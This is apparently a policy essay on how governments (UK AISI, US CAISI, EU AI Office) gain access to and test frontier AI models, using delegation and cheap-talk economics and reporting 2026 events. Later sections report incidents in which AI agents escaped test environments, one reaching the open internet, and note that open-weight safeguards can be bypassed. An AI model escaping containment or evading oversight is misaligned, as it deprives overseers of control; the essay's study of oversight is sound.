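Delegation leaves the minister worse off when the expert's bias is large. A minister who learns nothing chooses 0.5 and loses 1/12, or 0.083, on average. Her average loss is larger if she delegates to an expert with a bias above about 0.29, so she should keep the decision and ignore him. Dessein's general result is that delegation is better as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. A minister who knows little has more to gain from an expert's knowledge, so she can accept more bias.

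### Limits on the expert's freedom

The minister can also let the expert decide but forbid the decisions she has most reason to distrust. With a cautious expert, those are the strictest. Suppose she allows anything up to a cap of 1 − b. While m is below 1 − 2b, the expert's preferred decision is within the cap and she loses b², as before. Above that point he chooses the cap itself, which is sometimes a little too strict and sometimes a little too lax. Her expected loss is:

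b²(1 − 2b) + 2b³/3 = b² − 4b³/3

This loss is smaller than the loss from full delegation for every positive bias, and smaller than the loss from advice for every bias below 1/2. At exactly 1/2 the cap falls to 0.5, which is what the minister would choose with no information, so she might as well decide alone. The cap is set at 1 − b because she would choose that herself if she knew only that m was above 1 − 2b.

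Holmström proved in 1977 that a limit of this kind is the best arrangement in this setting. Melumad and Shibano extended the result in 1991 to experts whose bias varies with the circumstances, provided it does not vary too much. Ball and Gao (2023) trace this history in *Benefiting from Bias*. In *Optimal Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) found that the best rule allows every decision within a range when the expert's preferences are close enough to the principal's. One application is the regulation of a monopolist that knows its business better than the regulator does.

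A more biased expert should get a lower cap. If the minister doesn't know b, she may set the cap too high and get decisions that are too strict, or set it too low and waste what the expert knows. She must also be able to keep her promise to let him decide. If she overrules him whenever she dislikes his decision, he is only advising her. Legislation helps because a minister cannot easily set aside powers that Parliament has given to someone else.

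A government can sometimes make such a promise without a law. Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, studied a principal who deals with a long series of experts and so has a reputation to protect. The best arrangements resemble familiar ones, such as keeping the decision at the centre or letting experts decide up to a threshold. Ministers could build such a reputation by following AISI's advice up to some limit, but those who change jobs after a year or two have little time to do so.

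### When the expert has to find out

In the models so far, the expert already knows the truth, but AISI's staff have to discover it through weeks of testing. They may work harder if their findings determine a decision.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) centres on this effort. A principal and an agent both try to learn which of several projects is best, and each can fail. If the principal has formal authority and learns the answer, she picks her favourite project. If she doesn't learn it, she approves whatever the agent recommends, because choosing blindly could be worse. The agent then has real authority. Giving him formal authority makes him try harder, because she can no longer overrule him, but she loses control over the choice.

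Suppose a good policy is worth 100 to a minister, and the agency's favourite policy is worth 80 to her. If she keeps the decision, she has a 30% chance of learning the answer herself and the agency has a 40% chance. Her expected gain is:

30% × 100 + 70% × 40% × 80 = 52.4

If she delegates, the agency works harder and succeeds 70% of the time, while she makes less effort and succeeds 10% of the time. She now gets her favourite only if the agency fails and she succeeds:

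70% × 80 + 30% × 10% × 100 = 59

If the agency's favourite were worth only 40 to her, the same calculation would give 41.2 for keeping the decision and 31 for delegating it. Delegation is therefore better only if the expert responds to responsibility and the two sides agree enough about what is worth doing.

Aghion and Tirole also describe how agents gain real authority without any transfer of legal power when the principal has too much to supervise, must decide in a hurry or shares control with other principals. All three conditions apply well to government. A minister who has dozens of other problems and 30 days before a release will probably accept the testers' summary, so AISI may decide more than its legal position suggests.

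Their theory also bears on the argument about candour. An agent may tell a principal less if she has formal authority and wants very different things, because he fears how she will use the information. If their aims are close enough, his subordinate position can encourage him to share more. A developer that wants to fix its faults may therefore be open with a regulator, while one that wants to launch regardless may be more open with a tester who can't stop it. The British defence of voluntary testing applies only to developers that want to launch regardless, and they are also more likely to ignore the test.

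In Ball and Gao's model, an agent who may be biased can put effort into learning the truth but might fail, and the principal chooses in advance which decisions to allow. Sometimes she should forbid the decision he would make if he learned nothing. For instance, if a regulator tends to ask for moderate safeguards when in doubt, removing that option would force it to find out whether a model needs mild or strict ones. Under certain conditions on how much effort research takes, the principal even prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one. Without information, an unbiased agent would make the same decision as the principal, so banning that decision hurts her too. A slightly biased agent would make a slightly different one, so banning it hurts her less.

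A law built on this principle would look odd, because it might let the Commission leave a model alone or withdraw it, but not order the provider to fix it. The EU instead chose a graded range of measures, which suits officials who know the facts but gives those who don't an easy middle option.

### What people did in the laboratory

In *Authority and communication in the laboratory*, Lai and Lim (2012) tested whether people behave as the models assume. Uninformed principals could either give an informed agent the whole decision or keep it and hear the agent's unverifiable advice. In one game, delegating was worse for the principal than keeping the decision, even if the advice was uninformative. Nearly all principals kept the decision, and agents told the truth. In the other game, delegating was better. More principals delegated than asked for advice, but many still kept the decision. Lai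 and Lim think these principals expected agents to be less calculating than theory assumes and to reveal something useful.

In *The Lure of Authority* (2013), Fehr, Herz and Wilkening tested Aghion and Tirole's theory on 504 people, mostly students in Zurich. In each round a principal and an agent faced 36 cards. One lay face up and paid each of them 10 points. Of the 35 face down, one paid the principal 40, another paid the agent 40, and the rest paid nothing. Both players could buy a chance of seeing all the cards. The principal began with the right to choose a card and could give that right to the agent before either of them searched.

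In two versions, the agent's favourite card also paid the principal 35, so she would earn more on average by letting the agent choose. Theory predicted that every principal would delegate, but they did so 35.5% of the time in one version and 42.7% in the other. Those who delegated earned 30% more than those who did not in the first version and 45% more in the second. When the agent's favourite card paid the principal only 20, she should have kept control, but she gave it up about 15% of the time. Even with practice and a stronger reason to delegate, principals in a longer version delegated only 56.5% of the time in the last 25 of 50 rounds.

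Some principals seemed to dislike being overruled. Among those who had delegated, some found the best card themselves and then watched the agent choose another. They were less likely to delegate in the next round than principals who had found nothing, though both groups had earned the same from the agent's choice. Fehr and colleagues suggest that people keep decisions for themselves partly to avoid regret.

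Depending on the version, between 30% and 50% of the players without the right to choose made no effort to search, although a little effort would nearly always have left them better off. Players who held the right to choose but had seen nothing followed the other player's recommendation at least 94% of the time, which gave the other player what Aghion and Tirole call real authority.

Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, added the option of limited delegation. Their 466 participants in Amsterdam played managers and workers choosing among three projects. The worker knew which of four situations applied. In three of them, both wanted the same project. In the fourth, the worker's favourite earned him 120 points and the manager 10, the manager's favourite earned the manager 120 and the worker 10, and the third project earned each of them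 80. The chance of this conflict was 25%, 40% or 60%.

Workers mostly told the truth when their interests matched the managers'. When their interests conflicted, workers admitted it in only 2% to 12% of cases and usually claimed to be in one of the harmless situations. As the chance of conflict rose, managers who had to delegate allowed fewer projects, with the average falling from 2.6 to 1.7. Given the choice, 63% to 71% of managers kept the decision and asked for advice. With a 60% chance of conflict, 29% delegated when they could set limits, though nearly half of these allowed the worker just one project, which is hardly delegation. Without the option of setting limits, only 6% delegated.

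When the chance of conflict was 40%, managers in this experiment earned significantly more by keeping the decision and hearing the worker's advice than by delegating. The difference was not significant at the other two levels. At 60%, both approaches earned less than ignoring the worker and always choosing the same project. The managers believed more of the advice than they should have.

The experiments tested students playing for about 25 euros rather than ministers, and none involved the public scrutiny that comes with a government decision. Still, two patterns seem likely to carry over. People like to keep decisions for themselves even when they lose money by doing so, so the fact that Britain and the United States have kept theirs is weak evidence about whether advice works better. Advisers also tell the truth more often than the theory of cheap talk predicts, at least when their interests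 match the decision-maker's, so the table above probably overstates the loss from relying on the advice of honest civil servants.

### Developers, institutes and ministers

The delegation models have one expert and one principal, but in AI policy an institute such as AISI can be both. It is a principal when it listens to the developer, an informed expert whose bias is usually towards release, and an expert when it reports to ministers. In Britain and the United States the developer decides when to release its model, so governments have in effect delegated that decision to the most biased expert.

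An institute that can't test models itself depends on what developers tell it. If a developer has a bias of −0.1 and the minister decides after hearing from it directly, her loss is 0.031, as in the table, because lenient and cautious biases of the same size give the same loss. If she instead hands the decision to a cautious institute with a bias of 0.1, which also relies on the developer's word, the gap between the developer's bias and the decision-maker's doubles to 0.2. The developer then says "low risk" in 90% of cases instead of 70%, and the minister's loss rises to 0.071. If the institute could test the model and learn the truth, her loss would be 0.010. Most of the gain from a cautious expert body comes from its access to models, and without that access its caution leads developers to reveal less.

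Dessein found that a principal sometimes does best to give the decision to an intermediary. If the developer's bias is −0.3, the minister learns nothing from it, and her loss is 0.083 if she decides herself and 0.090 if she lets the developer decide. An institute with a bias of −0.15, halfway between hers and the developer's, could get two different messages from the developer, and letting that institute decide would reduce her loss to 0.066. This gives some support to people who want AISI to stay on friendly terms with companies. But if the law set a minimum level of safeguards and left the developer free to choose any level above it, her loss would be only 0.054, and she would not need an intermediary.

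An institute could be biased towards caution, towards the companies that give it access, or towards its government's aims. These biases could partly offset each other, and an outsider can't tell which is strongest.

The EU's arrangement resembles limited delegation from the legislature to the Commission. The AI Act gives the Commission powers but limits them with a computing threshold for extra duties, a ceiling on fines, a required level of concern before it can take some measures, and review by the Court of Justice. Most of these limits prevent excessive strictness. A provider that thinks a decision is too harsh can go to court, but the Commission does not have to act on an alert from the scientific panel, which would push it to be stricter. The act therefore protects better against an overcautious Commission than against one that cares too much about European competitiveness.

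In the model, a cap of 1 − b does not constrain a lenient expert, whose decisions never exceed it, so the minister's loss is still b². If she adds a floor at b, her loss is b² − 4b³/3 whichever way the expert leans. She needs to know roughly how biased he is, but not in which direction. The AI Act's duties to test models and report incidents work as a floor for developers, but the Act sets less of a floor for the Commission.

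Inside the Commission, the AI Office drafts decisions and the commissioners can refuse them. Dessein found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. A likely reason is that an expert who fears rejection proposes what will pass, which reveals less of what he knows. If the commissioners trust the AI Office, they would do better to sign most of its drafts routinely. The law may require their signature because they are politically accountable for each decision.

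### Where the models fit badly

Knowing the direction of the expert's bias matters most when the minister relies on advice, because she can't correct for the bias unless she knows whether her adviser overstates or understates risk. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof point out that this uncertainty need not strengthen the case for delegation. When the conflict between minister and expert depends on something only the expert can see, advice can carry more information than it does in Crawford and Sobel's model, and either advice or delegation may be better.

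The models also assume that the expert knows the truth. On AI, experts may know only a little more than ministers, especially about dangers that have not yet appeared. Suppose the expert's tests can move a sensible estimate only between 0.25 and 0.75, instead of across the whole scale. Delegating to him then reduces the minister's expected loss by 0.25/12, or about 0.021, through better information, but a bias of 0.2 adds 0.040. She would do better to ignore him, though she should delegate to an equally biased expert who knew the truth. Binding powers for experts are therefore easiest to justify where tests are good, as with some cyber-attacks, and hardest for claims about loss of control, on which tests so far settle much less.

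Experts who know only part of the truth will also disagree, and a minister who hears several can compare what they say. *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (Battaglini, Lai and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments in which two biased committee members advised a legislature. Under one rule the legislature could make any decision, and under the other it had to choose between a member's proposal and the status quo. The members improved its decisions despite their biases, although those with more extreme biases were less useful. Ministers could gain from hearing AISI alongside a company's engineers or a critical academic, if the advisers' biases are moderate.

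Asking experts one by one can make it harder to combine what they know. Fehrler, an economist at the University of Bremen, helped to develop a model in which experts must pay to become informed. In the model, experts whom a principal consults separately learn at least as much as members of a group that decides together, but the group combines its knowledge better because its members can talk in private. A laboratory experiment confirmed the trade-off. The EU's scientific panel is closer to the group, since it must agree on an alert. Its members may pool their knowledge well, but each has less reason to investigate alone.

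Cheap talk is also a poor description of evidence that others can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) contrasts it with older research in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. In that setting, hiding information often fails. If five developers could each prove how their model did on a safety test, the one with the best result would publish it. Observers would then think worse of the other four, so the next best would publish too, and so on until only the developer with the worst result stayed silent. This works only if everyone knows that the developers have results to publish. If a company can pretend it never ran the test, observers can infer little from its silence.

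Kartik's own model lies between the two, because the expert can lie but faces a penalty for it. One penalty is a damaged reputation, since a tester caught exaggerating will find it harder to persuade anyone next time. Publishing methods makes lying riskier still. If ministers ban models that raise an amateur's success rate by more than 5 points, an adviser who would prefer a limit of 4 is tempted to report a 4-point effect as 6. He could do this easily in a private briefing, but other scientists might catch him if he had to publish his data. AISI's testing software is public, but many of its results on particular models are not, so ministers get less of this protection than they might. Concern for reputation can also distort advice, because an expert who wants to seem well informed may hide how unsure he is.

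Both kinds of check work slowly for rare disasters. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 0.1%, and ten years pass without one. The first adviser's estimate gave that outcome a probability of 90%, and the second's gave it 99%. A minister who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right should now think there is a 52% chance that the second is right. She has learned almost nothing about which adviser is biased, although the two would probably recommend very different policies. A catastrophe would not settle the matter either, since one could happen even if the risk were only 0.1% a year.

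This also weakens the case for a cap on strictness. With a bias of 0.1, the cap binds in the most dangerous fifth of cases, so the expert has to make the same decision whether m is 0.8 or 1. The loss from this is small in the model because a decision that is slightly too lax is no worse than one that is slightly too strict. If the last step on the scale separates a serious but reversible accident from an irreversible one, the minister would rather accept some excess caution and keep the strictest measures available, perhaps for a short time and with a quick review by a court.

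## Whether voluntary access to models lasts

In the delegation models, a cautious expert body is most useful when it can test an AI model itself instead of relying on the developer's word. AISI tests models by agreement, while the European Commission has had a legal right to demand access since August 2026. Both arrangements ran into difficulty that autumn. In September, AISI did not have access to at least one of the newest American models, but in October the British government announced that the institute was testing the latest generation. The Commission sent its first formal demands in late August and had answers to its follow-up questions by early December, but it had not shown that it could get access to a model for its own testers.

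### Access before the summer of 2026

AI companies reportedly agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to let the new British institute test their models before release. A few months later, Politico reported that the institute could not get access to some of them. In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote that, if true, this would undermine the institute's mission. It asked the government which models the institute had tested, what it had found, whether any developer had declined to make changes, and which companies, if any, had refused access and why. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* reports that the responsible department did not respond when the magazine asked whether the institute had tested every model the companies had promised.

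The MPs relied on press reports and qualified their statement with "if true". The access problems reported in 2024 did not become the norm, since AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. But the institute's overview of those tests combined the results, so it did not answer the MPs' question about refusals.

In April 2026 Anthropic voluntarily gave AISI its first Mythos model to test. The UK government told business leaders in an open letter that AISI had found the model substantially better at cyber-attacks than any it had assessed before. AISI estimated that the capabilities of leading models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously.

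The EU had nothing similar. Anthropic had limited Mythos to selected technology and security companies, and AISI was the only public authority in Europe that had tested it directly, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. The Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic by May, but its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say whether it had asked for access. OpenAI offered the Commission its GPT-5.5 Cyber model without being pressed. Anthropic did offer Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, Agence Europe reported. Until its powers began in August, the Commission depended on developers to offer access, as AISI did. Developers had less reason to offer it to the Commission, because its testers had no record of finding faults that a developer wanted to know about.

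### A release without the British testers

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners. The model has looser safeguards than those the company sells to the public. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, AISI had not tested it, the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model, although it gave access to similar American organisations. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, also wrote that the company had declined.

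At about the same time, OpenAI let AISI test another leading model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release in early September. The institute therefore still had access to a model from at least one American company. A Cabinet Office spokesperson pointed to this testing when journalists asked about Mythos.

Three weeks later the problem seemed to spread. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. Its sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. ITPro asked both companies to confirm the report but had not heard back when it published *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

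### What AISI confirmed

Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, that AISI had tested Astra before its release. He also wrote that when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". AISI therefore did not have Mythos 5.1, but de Zoete's account suggests that Anthropic restricted access by country and did not single out the institute.

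In the passages that ITPro quoted, he did not say why Anthropic set that limit. The company gave AISI no explanation, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. Some Whitehall officials suspected that Anthropic had acted at Washington's request, but nobody had confirmed it, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the Financial Times report. Anthropic declined to comment. A week earlier it had said that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as quickly as possible. This implies that Washington had some say over who received the model, but it doesn't prove that Washington kept it from AISI.

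The evidence for the later request is better, though it still comes from anonymous sources. One of them, a senior US official, defended the request to Politico, saying that OpenAI and Anthropic were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". This seems inconsistent with AISI's early access to Astra, unless the policy concerned only the order of testing. OpenAI had submitted Astra to the American review, so the Americans may have finished first. The policy may also have been newer than the official claimed. AISI's spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied the report, telling ITPro that the institute continued to work closely with the US government and the companies.

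The two losses also had different effects. Opus 5.5 and the new GPT-6 models went on general sale, so AISI could still use them as a customer. It would lose access in the weeks before release, when a company can still fix faults easily, and perhaps access to the less restricted versions its researchers normally test. Mythos 5.1 had no public version that AISI could use instead.

### The announcement of 12 October

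On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express reported that he did not list the others and that ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. Bloomberg called the announcement a reversal of a US policy that had required White House approval first. Narayan described it more mildly, speaking of working with Washington "to retain access".

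Argon is an odd example if the purpose was to show that the September trouble was over, because it is Google's model and Politico's report was about OpenAI and Anthropic. A test of Argon is little evidence about whether those two companies had resumed sharing their models. Narayan presumably had them in mind too, because he spoke of the latest generation in general, but the public has to take that on trust.

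The recovery was quick, with the minister's speech coming 20 days after the launches of 22 September. Britain achieved it by lobbying. The Telegraph, which first reported the change, wrote that Narayan had pressed for it, and he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. When Bloomberg asked how durable the arrangement was, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He based his confidence on "the conversations we've had", which do not bind a later official who takes a different view.

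Ministers have since acted as if the access will last. Seven weeks after the speech, the prime minister offered AISI's expertise to other governments, which would have been awkward if the UK had no access to the models.

### The Commission's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models in their dealings with the office. Mondaq gives the date as Saturday 29 August, but a Commission spokesman had already confirmed the requests on 26 August (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The error may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology,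 wrote that weekend (Boursorama, 2026, *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*).

The spokesman said the requests had gone to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Virkkunen later said that about ten firms with the most advanced models were asked about safety and about 20 were asked about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Her list of recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese firms. Mondaq puts the copyright group alone at more than 30, but it has probably applied the total to one group, since Virkkunen's figures add up to roughly the spokesman's total.

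Mondaq reported that the companies in the copyright group, about 20 providers, had not published the detailed summaries of their training data that the law already required. They had also not joined the AI Office's informal compliance dialogues in a year of voluntary talks, so the Commission lost no goodwill by writing to them formally.

The safety questions covered model protection, testing by outside experts and monitoring after release. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler. Virkkunen said the Commission had also sent guidance on how an external evaluation should work, because the models had become so hard to assess.

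### Why a "simple" request still needs an answer

The AI Office headed its letters "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. To compel a reply, the Commission must issue a formal decision. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* applied the same distinction to the questions the Commission sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn, and noted that nobody outside knew which form those letters took.

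The AI Act does distinguish simple requests, which a provider need not answer, from binding ones, but as Mondaq explains, this applies to AI systems that the AI Office supervises under Article 75, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model. The August letters went to model providers about their duties as model providers, so they fall under Article 91. That article has a single kind of request, and a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to answer it risks a fine under Article 101. The European Commission also lists requests for information among the enforcement powers that began in August, separately from the dialogues that companies join by choice.

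The word "simple" in the heading therefore doesn't make an answer optional, though it may have led some companies to think so. A company that ignored a letter might cite the heading in its defence if the Commission tried to show it had been negligent. No such case had arisen by December.

### Answers, more questions and no test

Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon in November that the companies had answered the safety questions and that the AI Office was analysing their replies. She added that the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions the previous Friday, 6 November, about the incidents in which the companies' agents had escaped from test environments (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

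Other accounts date the questions about incidents to October. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* described a request sent on the advice of the scientific panel, but the subjects it lists (safety, external evaluation and monitoring) are those of the August letters. Some of the October reports may have mixed up the two rounds. Virkkunen's date is the best available for the second round, since she was describing her own department's letter. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Commission had the companies' replies on 24 November. KultureGeek is a minor technology site and the date lacks other support, but the Commission confirmed in early December that both companies had replied.

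Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the office still lacked an overall picture of how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe, and that it had learned of some from the press. She also said that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. Neither a legal duty to report nor a demand for documents can produce information that a company does not have.

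The Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December, or in January if the decision slipped, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission's spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

This statement is also the clearest evidence that the Commission had not yet used its power to evaluate a model, at least over these incidents. In September it was still building secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them. It would not say which models it meant. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk, which suggests the office was still working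 out how to run such tests. By then, AISI had been testing unreleased models for more than two years.

The delay matters because the models change. Three months passed between the first requests and the date KultureGeek gives for the last replies. If capabilities double every four months, as AISI estimated in the spring, they grow in three months by a factor of:

2^(3/4) ≈ 1.7

Both companies released new models in that time. Information about how a company controls its agents stays useful much longer than information about what a particular model can do, because a company tends to keep its procedures when it releases a new model.

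The companies can also argue against the Commission that the incidents happened during tests, and the AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Lawyers dispute how far the act applies here, Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said the rules do not apply during testing but begin to apply if a model breaks out and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggested the Commission could instead treat the escapes as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 supports this approach, since it covers risks from a model's development as well as its use.

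If an escaped agent ran on a model already on sale in the EU, the provider's duties had begun and the exemption offers little protection. If it ran on an unreleased model, the Commission must persuade a court that an escape counts as placing the model on the market. If the Commission lost that argument, its right to information would be weakest during development, when AISI does most of its useful work.

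### When a third government objects

In September there was no public sign of a quarrel between AISI and either company over a test result. If Politico's sources were right, the companies held back because their own government asked them to. This differs from the usual criticism of voluntary testing, which is that a company with something to hide will shut the testers out. AISI's reputation for discretion and its usefulness to engineers gave it no protection against the government's request, because the White House was not a party to its agreements and did not need its help.

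A British law would not necessarily have preserved access to the models. No organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, so a duty that applied only to models on sale in Britain would not have covered it. The AI Act also doesn't cover models that a company keeps out of Europe.

A law would have helped more with models sold in Europe, such as Opus 5.5 if Anthropic offered it there. The Commission could have demanded access after the launch and fined the company for refusing. An informal request from the White House is no excuse under Article 101, so the company would have had to choose between a fine and displeasing the White House. An American order would be harder to resist. A company under an export-control order like the one in June cannot lawfully give the model to a foreign regulator, whatever European law requires, and would probably stop selling the model in Europe.

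Neither a legal right of access nor a voluntary agreement guarantees that a government can examine an American model if the US government objects. A company can be penalized for refusing a legal demand, whereas under a voluntary agreement it can refuse and keep selling. But the Commission had not yet requested a model under its new powers, so nobody knows how a company would respond. On the evidence so far, AISI has had far more access to the models, but the Commission has a stronger claim to future access.

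### What would settle it

The number of models AISI tests is a poor measure of whether voluntary access works. If a company let the institute examine 19 of its 20 models, but not the most dangerous one, the public would learn little about the risk it cares about. The list that MPs requested in 2024 would be much better evidence, because it would show which models the institute saw, which it asked for and did not get, and why. The government could publish it without revealing any test results.

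A company sharing a model against its own interests would be even stronger evidence that voluntary access lasts. For example, a company might invite AISI back after the institute had publicly criticised its safeguards, or share a model while the US government was asking it to wait. The October announcement is weaker evidence than either, because access resumed only after the US government had changed its position. Another interruption would suggest that access lasts only as long as the US government does not object.

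The best evidence that the EU's legal right of access works would be a case in which a provider refused to open its model, the Commission ordered access and threatened or imposed a fine, the company gave way or lost in court, and testers then found something its documents had left out. That finding would matter as much as the order, because access that revealed nothing new would show only that the Commission could compel it. If the company fought the order for two years and replaced the model several times in the meantime, the right would have failed in practice even if the Commission eventually won.

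Several years without refusals would be harder to interpret. The threat of a fine could be enough to make companies comply, or the Commission could be asking only for what they are happy to give. Agreeing to demanding requests, such as access to an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off, would be much stronger evidence that the threat works than answering a questionnaire. The proceedings planned for December or January may give the first useful evidence, because OpenAI and Anthropic have a serious legal objection and good reason to raise it before the Commission starts routinely examining models inside companies' laboratories.

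## Who has the staff, money and independence to judge

A government body needs skilled testers to make use of a legal right to examine models, and its tests do little for the public if a superior can suppress the results. AISI has far more money than CAISI and years more testing experience than the AI Office, but it is part of a ministry. The AI Office has the strongest powers but is still building its testing team. CAISI lost two directors in 2026, and White House officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its assessments of models.

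### What the budgets pay for

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. That puts AISI's budget at roughly $80 million. If an experienced tester costs a government $300,000 a year, including a pension and equipment, CAISI could afford 33 testers with almost nothing left for computing. AISI could afford 100 and still have about $50 million for computing, research and other staff.

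The American government can spend more on testing than CAISSI's budget. President Trump's order of June 2026 assigned classified tests of cyber abilities to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks. The NSA is far larger than CAISSI. Budd (2026), a Republican senator who wants CAISSI to keep its role, praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" in a letter to two White House officials. That expertise is less useful for chemistry and biology, which CAISSI also covers.

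The AI Office has no comparable budget of its own. It is part of a Commission department, and that department and the commissioners above it decide how many posts and how much money it gets. A director who wanted 50 more testers would have to get them from colleagues with other priorities.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI has brought top technical people into government despite paying less than the private sector. They call these staff the institute's most critical asset and warn against spreading them over too many tasks. They want AISI to concentrate on work where it can add something unique rather than, for example, become a funder of research. British law can also make hiring harder, because it requires departments to choose civil servants on merit through open competition. The Civil Service Commission can allow exceptions, which helps an institute that needs a few rare specialists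 quickly.

The European Commission's hiring rules are less convenient. It normally selects permanent officials through long competitions, though it can hire specialists on temporary contracts. Staff must usually be EU citizens, but the Commission can grant exceptions. Many of the people who know how to test a frontier model work in London or San Francisco, so the AI Office probably loses more candidates to the citizenship rule than a department that regulates food or chemicals would.

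### The tests each body can run

AISI and CAISI both have staff who can test a model's ability to carry out cyber-attacks. In July 2026 they jointly examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One of their tests, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn a given security flaw into a complete, working attack. NIST reported that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on the same cyber tests and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

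CAISI can also compare models across many tasks. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 (NIST, 2026) plotted the best American and Chinese models on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves half the tasks, a model 400 points higher solves about 91% of them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 may be harder to trick with cleverly worded prompts than other Chinese open-weight models, but added that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can get round its safeguards.

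CAISI didn't need a company's permission for either of these July assessments, since anyone can download the models. The assessments show that CAISI has competent staff, but not how much it could learn about an American company's unreleased model.

CAISI relied on a private firm, Scale AI, for help with testing in chemistry. The two signed a research agreement in February 2025 and released their first test, DualChem, 20 months later. According to FedScoop, the government chose the subject and Scale contributed the skill in building tests. Scale's Max Fenkell said the company could do the same in any field the government cared about. This is a sensible way to stretch $10 million, but it leaves part of the government's expertise in a company that also builds tests for private customers, and the government would lose that part if Scale lost interest.

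### What the AI Office must build or buy

By early December 2026 the AI Office had not published an evaluation of its own. The time it has taken over its secure test environments may be justified, because an environment that leaks is dangerous. According to a letter from Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, a researcher reported in August that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment during performance testing and reached the open internet. If a model escaped during an official test, the regulator would find it hard to fine a company for the same failure.

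The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate models for it. Providers bring in external evaluators to help meet their own duties under Article 55 and the Code of Practice, and the AI Office must decide how far to trust those evaluators' results. In July it proposed a system for scoring the evaluators at an online workshop. It had selected 20 organisations with experience of evaluating general-purpose models, and experts from 19 took part.

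The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, dated 21 October 2026, introduces the report on that workshop. Under the proposal, an evaluator should know the relevant field, such as biology or cybersecurity, have the skills to evaluate models, and be free of the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence. Participants broadly welcomed the proposal but raised concerns and suggested clearer criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The AI Office says its views may change as the field develops.

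Much will depend on how the office combines its scores for skill and independence. If it averages them, an excellent evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer might get 9 out of 10 for skill and 3 for independence, the same average as a competent evaluator that has no such ties and gets 6 for both. The first is more likely to find a hidden fault but less likely to report it, and no amount of skill makes up for that. A minimum score for each would solve the problem but shrink an already small pool of evaluators.

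A score cannot remove an evaluator's dependence on the companies that pay it. Only about half a dozen companies build the leading models, so losing one as a customer would hurt an evaluator. Evaluators will therefore have a reason to be lenient unless someone other than those companies assigns them, as California's expert panel suggested.

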